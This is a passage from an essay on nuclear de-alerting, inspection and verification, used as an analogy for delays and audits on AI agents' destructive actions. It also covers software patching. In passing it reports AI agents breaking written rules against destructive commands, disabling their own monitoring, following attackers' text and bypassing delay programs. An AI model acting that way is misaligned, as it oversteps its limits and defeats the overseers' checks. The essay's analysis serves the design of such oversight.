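Two governments have used the argument to reject de-alerting proposals. Britain's 1998 Strategic Defence Review rejected proposals to end submarine patrols or store the submarines' warheads ashore. The review argued that sending a submarine to sea during a crisis could escalate it, and that storing warheads separately "could force a government into earlier and hastier decision making". Barack Obama had campaigned on taking US weapons off "hair-trigger alert", but his administration's 2010 Nuclear Posture Review kept the existing alert levels, arguing that lower ones could give an adversary "the incentive to attack before 're-alerting' was complete".

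Yet the British review also lengthened the submarine's notice to fire, so Britain evidently accepted a slow launch. Britain objected to keeping the submarine in port or its warheads in a depot, where an enemy could destroy them.

Payne's claim that prompt missiles give a president more time also applies to the days before an attack. Suppose refitting warheads takes ten days and a president fears war in twelve. To have them ready in time, the president must order the refit within two days, when the crisis might still end without war. If the missiles can launch in two minutes, the president can wait to see whether it does.

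In *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse*, Ford (2010), a former US special representative for nuclear nonproliferation, explains that de-alerting gives leaders more time once sensors report missiles, but may force them to act earlier in the preceding crisis. Opponents of de-alerting often compare this with 1914. Germany's war plan depended on major victories before Russia finished mobilising its larger army, so Germany could not wait while Russia mobilised.

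### Would enough weapons survive?

Kristensen and McKinzie call the re-alerting race a "straw man" because existing forces would also race to raise their readiness in a crisis. The United States would send more submarines to sea, load nuclear weapons onto its bombers and spread the bombers among more bases. Russia would move mobile missiles from their garrisons into forests. Each side would see much of this from satellites. The United States took similar steps during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

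They are right that de-alerting would not introduce such races. But in 2012 each country had about 900 warheads on alert, so neither could gain much by being first to ready the rest. Taking everything off alert would remove that protection. Their stronger argument is that enough weapons would survive an attack even then.

One analysis considered a case in which the United States and Russia had taken all their long-range nuclear forces off alert, and one secretly restored some missiles and fired two warheads at each of the other's silos. On average, 88 American warheads would survive a Russian attack, and 37 Russian warheads would survive an American one. Kristensen and McKinzie used Pentagon software to estimate that 37 Russian warheads aimed at US cities could cause more than 115 million casualties. The warhead counts include only missiles in silos, so submarines at sea would add to them.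 A 2012 Pentagon report to Congress concluded that even a surprise Russian attack could not prevent severe American retaliation, mainly because of American submarines at sea.

They also worked through an example that should favour the attacker. Two countries, Red and Blue, each have ten missiles in silos, and each missile carries ten warheads. In a crisis, Blue gets ready first and fires two missiles, which put two warheads on each of Red's silos. Each silo has a 95% chance of being destroyed. Blue still has 80 warheads, but the chance that at least one of Red's missiles survives is

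1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40

That one missile could destroy ten of Blue's cities. A 40% chance of losing ten cities should deter almost anyone who has a choice.

### When the missiles fail together

The 40% figure assumes that each missile's survival is independent of the others'. If one cause determined whether all ten survived or all were destroyed, the chance of retaliation would be only 5%, the same as each missile's chance of surviving. No pattern of survival could raise it above 50%, which is ten times 5%, so assuming independence puts the result near the top of the possible range.

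Red's missiles might also survive but be unable to launch, for example because the attack had cut their links to Red's leaders. If the chance of such a shared failure is s, the chance of retaliation falls to

(1 − s)(1 − 0.95^10)

How much this matters depends on what Blue hopes to gain.

 

The calculation in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game theory paper, balances the gain from a successful first strike against the damage from retaliation. Let π be the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, V what the attacker gains if it does, D the damage if the enemy retaliates, and I the cost of mounting the attack. If waiting is safe, striking pays only when V exceeds

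V* = (I + (1 − π)D)/π

The table applies this to Red and Blue, leaving out I because it would be tiny compared with the loss of ten cities.

| What happens to Red's missiles | Chance of retaliation | Gain needed to justify a strike |
|---|---|---|
| Each survives or fails independently | 40% | 67% of D |
| The same, with a 25% chance that none can launch | 30% | 43% of D |
| The same, with a 50% chance that none can launch | 20% | 25% of D |
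| All survive or all fail together | 5% | 5% of D |

In a re-alerting race, however, waiting may not be safe. Suppose Blue's leaders think there is a chance q that Red will attack if they wait, and that this would also cost them D. Even if they have nothing to gain from a war, striking first looks better to them when

q > 1 − π

If the chance of retaliation were 40%, they would have to think a Red attack more than 40% likely, but if it were 5%, a slight suspicion would be enough. The survival calculation is therefore much more reassuring about a greedy leader than about a frightened one, and the objection is mostly about frightened leaders.

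For larger forces, bad luck with individual missiles hardly matters. If each missile's survival is independent and five survive on average, the chance that none survives is below 1%. But if the attack has a 25% chance of cutting off every missile from its commanders, the chance of no retaliation is at least 25%, however many missiles survive. The figures of 88 and 37 are averages, so they don't show this risk.

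Shared failures can hurt the attacker too. If one of Blue's two missiles failed, each of Red's silos might face one warhead instead of two. One warhead has about a 78% chance of destroying a silo if two have a 95% chance, so Red's chance of keeping at least one missile would rise to 92%. Blue's leaders can't test the whole attack beforehand, which should make them more cautious.

De-alerting can make many missiles depend on a shared resource, such as a warhead depot or a small number of trained crews. Kristensen and McKinzie propose central storage for the warheads they would remove first. Their survival figures count silos, but a missile in an undamaged silo is useless if its warhead was destroyed in a depot. This would hardly matter after their first step, which would leave 660 American and 700 Russian warheads on alert, but it would be a serious problem if both countries later stored all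 their warheads.

It is also uncertain whether the threat of a small retaliation would deter an attack. Red's leaders would know that firing their last missile could bring 80 warheads down on their own cities, and they might surrender instead, but Blue could not count on that. Thirty-seven warheads would be ample if threatening an enemy's cities were enough to deter it. Payne would want far more, because he has doubted that a small arsenal could cover enough targets in Russia, China and smaller hostile states.

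### Two gunmen at a poker table

A delay could also calm a crisis. Karas (2001), in *De-alerting and De-activating Strategic Nuclear Weapons*, imagines two gunmen playing poker. If they wear their guns, each has to be ready to draw first when they quarrel. If they left their guns with the barkeeper, they can still fetch them and fight outside, but they have time on the way to consider whether the quarrel is worth dying for.

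This works only if both men reach their guns at about the same time and neither can easily shoot the other on the way to the bar. Karas, an analyst at Sandia National Laboratories, turned these conditions into two criteria. "Survivability balance" means a measure should not make either side's forces as a whole much easier to destroy. "Timing equivalence" means both sides should need about the same time to return their weapons to alert.

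The first criterion allows some loss of protection. American bombers became easier to destroy when they came off alert, but the United States had submarines at sea, so nobody seriously doubted that it could still retaliate. Russia kept only one or two submarines on patrol in the late 1990s, so the same measure could leave it much more exposed. The table gives Karas's assessment of several measures, based on 1998 forces.

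| Measure | Survivability balance | Timing equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| Store warheads from silo missiles centrally | Depots become valuable targets, and US submarines could still hit Russian silos | Russia regains more warheads per missile, but the US can rearm bombers within days |
| Disable a part in each silo missile | Warheads stay in their silos, but the missiles can't escape by launching | Quick to reverse, so neither side can build up a long lead |
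| Remove warheads from submarines in port | Russia loses more, because most of its submarines are there | Russia has more missiles to reload |
| Keep US submarines out of range of Russia | Submarines stay hidden and Russian silos are safer | Submarines might return before Russia could restore its own missiles |

Karas found no measure that convincingly met all his criteria, which also covered cost, visibility to the other side and effects on arms control treaties. He did not conclude that de-alerting must be dangerous. How strictly to apply the criteria depends on how many surviving weapons a country thinks it needs, so the disagreement about 37 warheads matters here too.

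Timing equivalence also complicates Kristensen and McKinzie's claim that a three-month re-alerting race is much better than a three-hour one. A slower race gives leaders more time to talk, but it can also give the winner a longer lead. A side that works 10% faster finishes a three-hour race 18 minutes ahead, which is less than the half hour a missile may need to reach the other country. The same side would finish a three-month race nine days ahead.

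Such a lead is less dangerous if weapons return to service one by one, because the slower side would already have about 90% of its force ready. The same lead would be very dangerous if none of the slower side's weapons could be used until a last step, such as the delivery of a code. A good plan therefore has both sides return a few well-protected weapons to service early.

Bruce Blair, a prominent advocate of de-alerting, would not recommend a unilateral step that put the survival of a country's nuclear forces at risk. Much of the dispute is therefore about particular measures. An objection to storing warheads in a few depots, for example, does not apply to a slower launch from a hidden submarine.

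Even a well-balanced delay could make other kinds of war more likely. Karas warns that conventional war may seem safer if nuclear war seems further away. A government might also try to seize territory before its rival could restore its missiles, for example by taking a border province in three days when restoring them would take two weeks. Karas weighs this risk against that of an unintended nuclear war, but doesn't estimate either. The risk of these other wars resembles the moral hazard that Chan and colleagues expect from easy rollback.

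### More time to decide without slower missiles

Launch time is how long a weapon takes to leave after the order, and decision time is how long a leader can wait before giving that order. Ford argues that decision time is what matters, and that a country can lengthen it without slowing its weapons. A missile that can launch in two minutes is dangerous mainly when a leader believes it must launch before enemy warheads land.

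Ford would weaken that belief by protecting command posts and communications so they still work after an attack. A president who is confident that they could retaliate the next day can ignore the deadline, and a false alarm is exposed when no warheads arrive. The missiles stay ready, so neither side has to race to re-alert them. Soviet procedure seems to have worked partly like this, since it normally required confirmation of nuclear explosions before a launch.

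Better communications are a good answer to the race, but they leave the quick launch available to a frightened president and don't prevent an accidental one. They are also expensive. Karas notes that both countries' armed forces had tended to choose more or better weapons over stronger command systems.

Ford's other proposal, better missile defences, is more doubtful because it can shorten the rival's decision time. If a defence stopped 80% of the 37 surviving Russian warheads, only about seven would get through. Russia would then have more reason to launch early, before an American attack could reduce its force to 37. Karas says Russia's possible responses to an American defence include keeping its ten-warhead missiles on alert.

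Engineers could also fit missiles with radio-controlled explosives, like those that destroy stray missiles during tests. A government could then stop a mistaken launch in flight, which is close to having an undo window, but this would gain only a few minutes. The enemy might break the detonation codes and destroy the missiles itself, or might see the launch and fire back before learning that the missiles were gone.

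The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) wants the United States to make its silo missiles slower to launch and give up its options for rapid launch, without waiting for Russia. The United States would then have no reason to put the missiles back on high alert in a crisis and could rely on its submarines instead. This would remove one side's reason to race to put missiles back on alert, provided that its leaders kept to the plan in a crisis.

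### When it pays to drop a delay early

A delay is stable if nobody gains much by ending it early. Most delays on AI agents' actions easily meet this condition. If an administrator releases a queued deletion a day early, the company saves a day's storage, and nobody else has a reason to rush in response.

The test can fail even inside one company. Suppose two departments' agents both want the last $10,000 of a shared budget, and each request waits an hour. Whoever persuades an administrator to skip the wait gets the money, so both departments will ask. The company can remove this advantage by collecting requests until noon and deciding them together, much as the E-mini reopened with an auction. Skipping the wait then gains a department nothing, and the company still reviews the requests.

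Backups give less protection when a single failure can destroy them all. If a company has three copies of a database and each has a 10% chance of being lost, the chance of losing all three is 0.1% when the losses are independent. If one command can delete all three, the chance may be as high as 10%. PocketOS had this problem because Railway kept the live data and the ordinary backups on the same volume. Keeping one copy where the agent's credentials can't reach it protects the data better than keeping several within reach.

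Such a copy also lets a company follow Ford's advice to governments, which is to survive the damage and respond afterwards. A company that can restore its database within minutes has less need to delay every deletion, though irreversible actions still need a delay.

Ordinary agent work has no counterpart to deterrence. A nuclear force is useful partly because an enemy believes it can strike back, so a delay that weakens that belief can do harm even if no one launches a missile. A company's ability to send an email or delete a file immediately does not deter anyone from attacking it.

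Even a race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, would lack this kind of deterrence. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that such a race offers no credible second strike. In its model, a developer cannot make a catastrophe less likely by waiting. The model's threshold for deploying a system also stays the same however damaging the catastrophe would be, so fear of the damage would not hold back a developer the way it can hold back a nuclear attacker.

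## Checking that a delay is really in place

In April 1999, the Pentagon told Congress that it saw no good way to take nuclear missiles off alert. Edward Warner, an assistant secretary of defense, told a Senate subcommittee that many of the measures were impossible to verify (*Statement of the Honorable Edward L. Warner, III*, 1999). Those that governments could verify, such as removing warheads, looked highly destabilising, because putting the warheads back in a crisis "could very easily set off a dangerous chain of events".

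If rivals can see a delay being put in place, they can probably also see it being removed. Taking warheads off hundreds of missiles is a big, visible job, and so is putting them back. A rival's satellites would probably spot the warheads being put back, which could set off a race to re-alert. Rivals can't see a change to a submarine's orders, so reversing it wouldn't alarm them, but making it wouldn't reassure them either.

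Warner preferred to tackle false alarms directly. The United States and Russia had agreed in 1998 to share data on missile launches and set up a joint warning centre in Moscow. Kristensen and McKinzie report that a US commission was calling for the centre's revival about ten years later, so it had evidently made little progress.

### What an inspector could see

Karas judged de-alerting measures partly by their visibility, meaning whether the other side can see that a sudden attack is impossible. The table applies this criterion to four measures.

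| Measure | What inspectors could check | What could stay hidden | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove warheads | Whether randomly chosen missiles are empty | Spare warheads kept elsewhere, or reloading between visits | Secure storage and replacement equipment |
| Disable a part in each missile | Whether the part is missing or switched off | A backup that does the same job | Intrusive inspections |
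| Block the silo doors | Whether the door mechanism still works | A fake or flimsy obstruction | Clearing the door for every repair or inspection |
| Lower the readiness of submarines at sea | Nothing | The whole measure | Almost none |

Karas saw little benefit in monitoring the depot where removed warheads are stored. Inspectors would have to follow each warhead from its missile to the depot, and they would still need to check the missiles because spare warheads could be hidden elsewhere. Remote sensors on the silo doors would be more useful, because they would promptly reveal any large-scale reloading. Missiles on trucks are harder to monitor, since each shelter would need its own costly system to track everything going in or out.

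A Russian analyst whom Karas quotes objected to the cost of storing about 3,600 warheads at 19 missile bases. Each base would need a guarded, climate-controlled building costing several million dollars, and each missile would need an electronic dummy warhead so that crews could keep monitoring the missile's condition. Karas wasn't fully persuaded, because Russia had already agreed to retire most of these missiles under another treaty.

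Disabling a part comes closest to escaping Warner's dilemma, because crews can restore the part so quickly that neither side could build up a long lead. If crews had to open the silo door to do this, door sensors would also expose any attempt to restore many missiles at once. However, an inspector who sees an empty slot can't be sure that the missile needs the missing part. To prove there is no backup, a government would have to hand over detailed missile designs.

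Blocking a silo door can be as simple as piling rocks on it. A satellite photograph can't prove that the door is blocked, because the pile may be fake or the door may be strong enough to push it aside. The rocks also keep inspectors from seeing the missile underneath. Karas suggested covering all the silos and uncovering only the one the inspectors choose. The rocks would still make maintenance harder, especially for Russia, whose ageing liquid-fuelled missiles probably needed more of it.

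Inspectors could check a submarine's distance from its targets, though they can't see its readiness. Karas outlines a scheme in which Russia would name an American submarine, which would have to surface within a few hours. Observers would fly out to confirm where it was, then wait for an agreed period before reporting its position. The other submarines would stay hidden.

The amount of checking needed depends on how much damage cheating could do. People who think a few hundred well-hidden nuclear weapons will deter any attack can tolerate some uncertainty about the rest. In 1991, President Bush deliberately skipped lengthy negotiations when he withdrew some of the shorter-range American nuclear weapons. Crews could start returning NATO's nuclear bombs in Europe to alert out of sight in their vaults, though Kristensen and McKinzie think related activity would probably give them away.

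### Ten inspections a year

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, gives a realistic idea of how many missiles inspectors might get to see. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, each side could make ten visits a year to bases with deployed weapons. On each visit, its inspectors could choose one missile at short notice and count its warheads. The host could cover the warheads to protect secrets, as long as inspectors could still count them.

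Suppose a country has promised to keep its missiles empty but has secretly reloaded a share p of them. If inspectors choose n missiles at random, the chance that they find at least one loaded missile is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If the country has reloaded 40 of its 400 missiles, p is 0.1, and ten inspections have a 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, chance of finding at least one reloaded missile. If it has reloaded only four, the chance is about 10%. The last column below assumes that inspectors never open the same missile twice.

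| Missiles secretly reloaded, of 400 | Chance of finding one in ten inspections | Inspections needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | 211 |
| 40 | 65% | 28 |
| 100 | 94% | 11 |

Even these odds are generous, because New START's ten visits also had to cover submarine and bomber bases.

Repeated inspections work well against slow cheating but are nearly useless against a fast breakout. If the 40 missiles stay loaded for three years, 30 inspections have about a 96% chance of finding at least one. But ten inspections a year leave about 36 days between visits, so a country that reloads one missile a day could have 36 ready by the next visit. That visit would have only a 9% chance of finding one. Door sensors protect better against a fast breakout because they can raise the alarm on the first day.

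Four hidden missiles with ten warheads each could attack only 20 silos if each silo took two warheads. But if the other country had moved all its warheads to a few central depots, those 40 warheads would be more than enough to destroy the depots. So central storage, though it looks like the most visible form of de-alerting, needs inspections strict enough to catch very small violations.

### What New START's expiry changed

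Inspectors under New START, which expired on 5 February 2026, counted the warheads on missiles. Anyone checking that warheads had been removed would have to do the same, though the treaty never required the United States or Russia to take missiles off alert.

The inspections had stopped well before the treaty expired. The two governments paused them in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended them in 2023, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. Before the pandemic there had been 18 inspections a year, including eight at sites with only non-deployed equipment. Some people were already calling the treaty a "zombie" before it expired, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*. Its expiry ended the legal right to inspect and the binding limits on weapons, so a de-alerting agreement would now need new inspection rights.

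*New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Russia had offered to respect the treaty's limits informally for a year, but the United States let the treaty lapse without answering. Six days later, Russia's foreign minister said that Russia would keep to the limits as long as the United States did. The offer did not include verification.

Each country can still learn a lot from satellites and other intelligence, even without inspectors on the ground. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that the US State Department concluded Russia had probably been close to the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads for much of 2024 and might have exceeded it by a small number. The department was confident that there had been no large violation, but this kind of monitoring could easily miss four reloaded missiles.

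The federation's *Inspections Without Inspectors* proposes "cooperative technical means", under which each country would help the others' satellites check its forces. The satellites would count launchers and bombers, but a silo looks the same from above whether or not the missile inside has a warhead. The method might work better for submarines in port. Karas had suggested that crews could remove the missiles' nosecones and open selected tubes, so that satellite images would show whether the warheads were gone.

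### Where an agent's delay sits

An inspector may not know where to look for a delay. If a company says that its AI agents wait 24 hours before deleting a database, that wait might be in the agents' written instructions, in the program that runs them, or in the outside service that stores the database.

| Where the delay is | Who can check it | How it can be switched off |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's instructions | Anyone the company allows to read them | Someone edits the text, or the agent fails to follow it |
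| The program that runs the agent | The company's engineers, and outsiders if they get access | Someone changes the program or a setting, or the agent reaches the service by another route |
| The outside service | Any customer who can run a test | The service's staff remove it, or a customer uses an option to skip it |

An instruction to wait is easy to read, but it is weak evidence that a delay is in place, because the agent has to choose to obey it every time. PocketOS's agent broke its written rules against destructive commands. An agent can also lose track of an instruction during a long job, or follow an attacker's text instead.

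A delay in the surrounding program doesn't depend on the agent's judgment. When the agent asks for a deletion, the program queues the request and doesn't send it to the service until the next day. The delay fails if the agent can change the program or has a password for contacting the service directly. Agents have occasionally weakened their own monitoring, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The program should therefore run under an account that the agent can't control and hold the only password that permits deletions.

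An outside service can delay a request no matter which agent sent it or what that agent's instructions were. Railway's 48-hour undo window works this way. A customer can check it without understanding Railway's code by deleting a worthless volume and trying to get it back. The service's staff can still remove the delay, and the customer may not find out until the next test.

### Why software is harder to inspect

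A company can copy an agent far more easily than a government can copy a missile. It might show an auditor an agent that waits 24 hours while running another that doesn't. The auditor can't learn whether the second agent has a delay by checking the first.

Engineers can also change software almost instantly. They can switch off an agent's delay a minute after the auditor leaves and switch it back on before the next visit. Restoring a disabled missile, by contrast, takes a crew hours, so a morning inspection is still informative that afternoon. The sampling formula assumes that what inspectors see stays true for a while, so occasional visits are a poor way to check software. Most agents also run on private systems that hold customer data and trade secrets, which companies have good reasons not to show inspectors.

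Inspecting the machine itself also reveals little. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) contrasts nuclear inspectors, who can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, with inspectors at an AI data centre, who would find no physical trace of which computations were allowed. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes a similar comparison with two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside. A treaty banned only one of them, but their warheads differed, so inspectors had a physical difference to check. AI has no equivalent measurement that experts would all accept.

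### Why it can also be easier

Auditors can test software far more often than inspectors can open missiles. If a service skips the delay on 1% of deletions, ten test deletions have about a 10% chance of catching a skip, the same chance that ten inspections have of finding at least one of four loaded missiles among 400. But a program can run 300 test deletions in an afternoon, which raises the chance to about 95%.

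Testing every command that can destroy data can be better than testing at random, because software usually fails in a consistent way. Railway's delay window apparently covered single volumes but not whole projects, so a thousand more tests on volumes would have missed the gap. The tests also need to look like ordinary requests, or a dishonest operator could apply the delay only to the tests.

Public code lets outsiders look for such gaps, but they also need to know that the published program is the one running. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains a way to check this, called remote attestation. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the machine's operating system can't read. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the program, a short string that changes if the program does, and signs it with a key that traces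 back to the manufacturer. An outsider can then compare this fingerprint with one calculated from the published code.

The outsider has to trust the manufacturer, and the protection isn't perfect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that attackers can learn secrets by measuring a chip's power use or timing. It also reports that the version for AI chips doesn't yet work for jobs spread over several chips. That limitation is a serious problem for anyone trying to verify how a company trained a large model, but it matters much less for a delay, because a program that holds requests in a queue is small and can run on one ordinary processor, wherever the model runs.

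A matching fingerprint doesn't prove that every action goes through the program. The fingerprint should also cover the program's settings, including who may change them. At Term Finance, anyone could have read the seven-day delay on the public blockchain just before the attacker cut it to zero. The program also needs a clock that the company can't move forward, since otherwise the company could end a 24-hour delay after a second.

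A signed log can then show whether the program enforced the delay. Each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before, so nobody can alter or remove an old entry without causing a mismatch in the next one. If the log records a request at nine on Monday and its release at nine on Tuesday, the program held the request for a day, provided an independent clock supplied the times. An agent that bypassed the program would leave no entry, but the auditor can find such cases by comparing the log with the outside service's records. For example, a payment that appears in the bank's records but not in the log skipped the delay.

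### Checking agreements between governments

Governments that wanted to slow each other's agents could not rely on a friendly auditor with full access. Recent research on how they might check on each other without one mostly covers the training and large-scale use of AI models rather than delays. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a 2025 review, finds that many researchers would rather track chips than software, much as nuclear inspectors track uranium.

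*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out six largely independent ways to check how a country uses its AI chips. One relies on security features inside the chips, and two rely on separate devices that record network traffic or measurements such as power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. All six are meant to establish which models, data and code a country ran. A delay is code, so in principle the same methods could check for one.

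Baker and colleagues think governments could eventually trust such checks, but expect that countries could get around the chip and device methods until research makes substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes need the least preparation. They might suit delays fairly well, because an engineer has to switch the delay off and colleagues may notice. How well the programmes work depends on how many people know the delay is off and how loyal those people are.

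*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed design for one of the network devices. One would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world and make a fingerprint of all the traffic. The inspecting country would receive only the fingerprints. It could later pick some at random and demand that the original data go to a secure facility to be checked against them, so the data centre couldn't substitute different data without being detected.

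The chance of catching a false record follows the same formula as the chance of catching a violation in the missile inspections. If 0.1% of records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one. At New START's rate of ten inspections a year, that many would take 320 years. The traffic would carry times as well as fingerprints, so a record of it might also show how long an agent's request had waited before leaving the building.

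The device exists only as a design. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration version would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The design depends on somebody guarding the building against hidden cables and transmitters. It does not cover the later checking of the data, which is left to other research, or undeclared data centres.

Undeclared computers are probably the hardest part of checking a delay. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for AI agreements and asked which checks would fail first as dangerous AI came to need fewer chips. They concluded that governments could keep monitoring known facilities and newly made chips, but would lose the ability to find hidden ones. Satellites reliably spot data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 high-end chips, but may miss smaller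 ones. The research group Epoch AI has traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner but has located the buildings for only 15% of them. That search covered only large sites, so a determined government could find more.

An agent that moves money or deletes files can run on far fewer than 10,000 chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that checking how a country uses a model requires knowing about every running copy. It suggests using strong security to keep the model inside one data centre and monitoring that centre closely. This can't work for models that anyone can download.

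Karas's inspectors faced the same problem with spare warheads, and his answer was to check the missiles, because a warhead is useless without one. For many agents, the equivalent of the missile is an outside service they need in order to act. A bank that holds every large payment for a day doesn't need to know how many agents exist or what their instructions are, because they all have to use the bank to move the money. This doesn't help when the same organisation controls both the agent and the system it acts on. If an army's agent operates the army's own drones, no outside service can hold up the action, and a rival would have to check for the delay using methods that mostly exist only as designs.

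## What waiting costs when rivals do not wait

A company that delays only its own agents may lose business to a competitor whose agents act at once. A bank that holds every large payment for a day doesn't put any one customer at this disadvantage, because it slows them all equally. Whether a company should delay its agents anyway depends on how valuable speed is and who bears the losses from mistakes.

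### A race between two firms

Suppose two firms use AI agents to send binding offers to customers. Each firm can hold its agents' offers for review or send them immediately. If both make the same choice, each takes in $10 million. If only one waits, the faster firm takes $4 million of business from the slower one.

A firm that acts at once also makes mistakes that cost $6 million. The firm pays $2 million of that, and its customers and other outsiders pay $4 million. To keep the example simple, we assume that waiting prevents all these mistakes and has no other cost. The table shows what each firm earns, in millions of dollars.

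| | Firm B waits | Firm B acts at once |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A waits | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 6, B earns 12 |
| Firm A acts at once | A earns 12, B earns 6 | A earns 8, B earns 8 |

If firm B waits, firm A earns $12 million by acting at once and $10 million by waiting. If B acts at once, A earns $8 million by doing the same and $6 million by waiting. A earns more by acting at once in either case, and so does B. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both firms act at once and earn $8 million each, although they would have earned $10 million each if both had waited.

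Let g be the business that the faster firm takes, E the total cost of its mistakes and s the share of that cost it pays itself. Acting at once is the better choice when

g > sE

The next table changes only the share, again in millions of dollars. Each firm earns 10 in every row if both wait.

| Share of its mistakes a firm pays for | It alone acts at once | Both act at once | Better choice for each firm | Cost to outsiders if both act at once |
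|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8 | 4 | Wait | 0 |
| One third | 12 | 8 | Act at once | 8 |
| None | 14 | 10 | Act at once | 12 |

A firm that bears all the harm from its mistakes should wait even if its rival doesn't. A company whose agent might delete the company's own database would bear most of that harm itself, so competition is a weak reason for it to skip a delay.

If firms pay for none of their mistakes, they earn the same whether both wait or both act at once. They then have no reason even to agree on a delay, so pressure to wait has to come from customers, courts or governments. In this example, making each firm pay for more than two thirds of the harm would make waiting the better choice. But catastrophic errors are rare, so a firm may go years without one and conclude that E is small. It may also go bankrupt before paying for the damage.

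### The PHP fixes of October 2026

In cyber defence the rival is an attacker, and waiting can leave a security flaw unfixed. PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites, had two flaws that could let an outsider run code on a server without logging in.

According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer noticed the first signs of one security flaw in 2024 while fixing something else. The security team devised several repairs, but each had a drawback, such as breaking older software. The team decided by consensus, and nobody knew of a way to exploit the flaw, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation says the team "feared the repercussions of shipping the wrong choice". It now calls the delay "a structural failure" and says the team has begun to move to majority decisions. The delay had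 no end date, so fear of making a mistake could prolong it indefinitely.

On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a way to exploit the flaw, and OpenAI reported the same underlying problem. The foundation made the repair its top priority but did not publish it until 21 October, 71 days later. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) explains that part of that time went into getting the fix to the largest web hosts first. This form of staged commitment made sense while few attackers knew of the flaw, because a published fix also shows attackers where the flaw is.

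*PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that the secret began to leak on 20 October, when Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working. The foundation moved the release forward by a day but still needed time to package the fix. The foundation says the software distributor Chainguard then published the fix before the agreed time, which let attackers study it while most PHP users were still waiting. Chainguard did not answer Greig's questions. If the foundation's account is right, this was the prisoner's dilemma in practice, because Chainguard's customers could protect themselves early while everyone else bore the extra risk.

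InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the patches were released. Constantin's *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (2026) reports that Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement and hundreds of thousands within two hours after it. The next day, officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan said they had not seen an attack succeed. The vice-president of Germany's cyber agency had expected attackers to be much faster.

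Whittaker attributes the mild outcome to the early distribution of the fix, but also to luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. Hunt (2026), in *Weekly Update 527*, doubts that the urgent response explains it, since a great many neglected sites stayed unpatched and apparently came to no harm. This good objection suggests that waiting a few more hours would have done most sites little harm, though nobody could have known that on 21 October, and the large hosts were more attractive targets.

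The rush to patch also disrupted services. Dowling (2026), in *PHP2Shell was exploited before the patch shipped*, counts 32 UK government services that went offline, mostly as a precaution during patching. Banks and airlines in Japan also took services down. According to InfoQ, server operators spent the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell whether it had arrived. A one-hour test would have added little to that time. A company that wants to patch quickly would gain more from a good list of its software than from skipping tests.

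### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike rushed out an update to help its software on Windows computers recognise a new kind of attack. The update made the software check a 21st value when only 20 existed, which crashed the computers and caused enormous damage.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it had hit about 8.5 million machines by then. Many crashed again whenever they started, so they couldn't download the correction and people had to repair them by hand. The insurer Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft.

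CrowdStrike already let customers stay a version or two behind on the main program, but it sent small updates about new threats to everyone at once so that they could counter attacks quickly. If it had sent the faulty update to 1% of machines and waited an hour, someone would very probably have noticed the crashes, and roughly 85,000 machines would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike has since promised to release these updates in stages, starting with a small test group.

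Customers and stranded airline passengers suffered most of the harm. CrowdStrike's shares lost about a third of their value within two weeks, but a company in that position still pays for only part of the harm it can cause.

### Which defences can wait

An invented example shows when a staged release is worth the time. A company has 1,000 servers and a new security fix. The fix has a 1% chance of being faulty, and a faulty fix would cost the company $5,000 for each server that gets it. Each break-in costs $50,000. The company can install the fix everywhere at once, or try it on 20 servers for two hours and stop if they fail.

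| Unpatched servers that attackers break into per hour | Expected cost of patching all at once | Expected cost of trying 20 first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $50,000 | $491,000 |
| 0.05% | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 0.005% | $50,000 | $5,900 |

Even a two-hour test does far more harm than it prevents if attackers are breaking in quickly, but it is well worth running if hardly anyone knows about the flaw. The company should therefore shorten the delay when word of a flaw leaks, as the PHP Foundation did. It can also treat some flaws differently from others. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug*, describes another PHP flaw that did not get an emergency patch.

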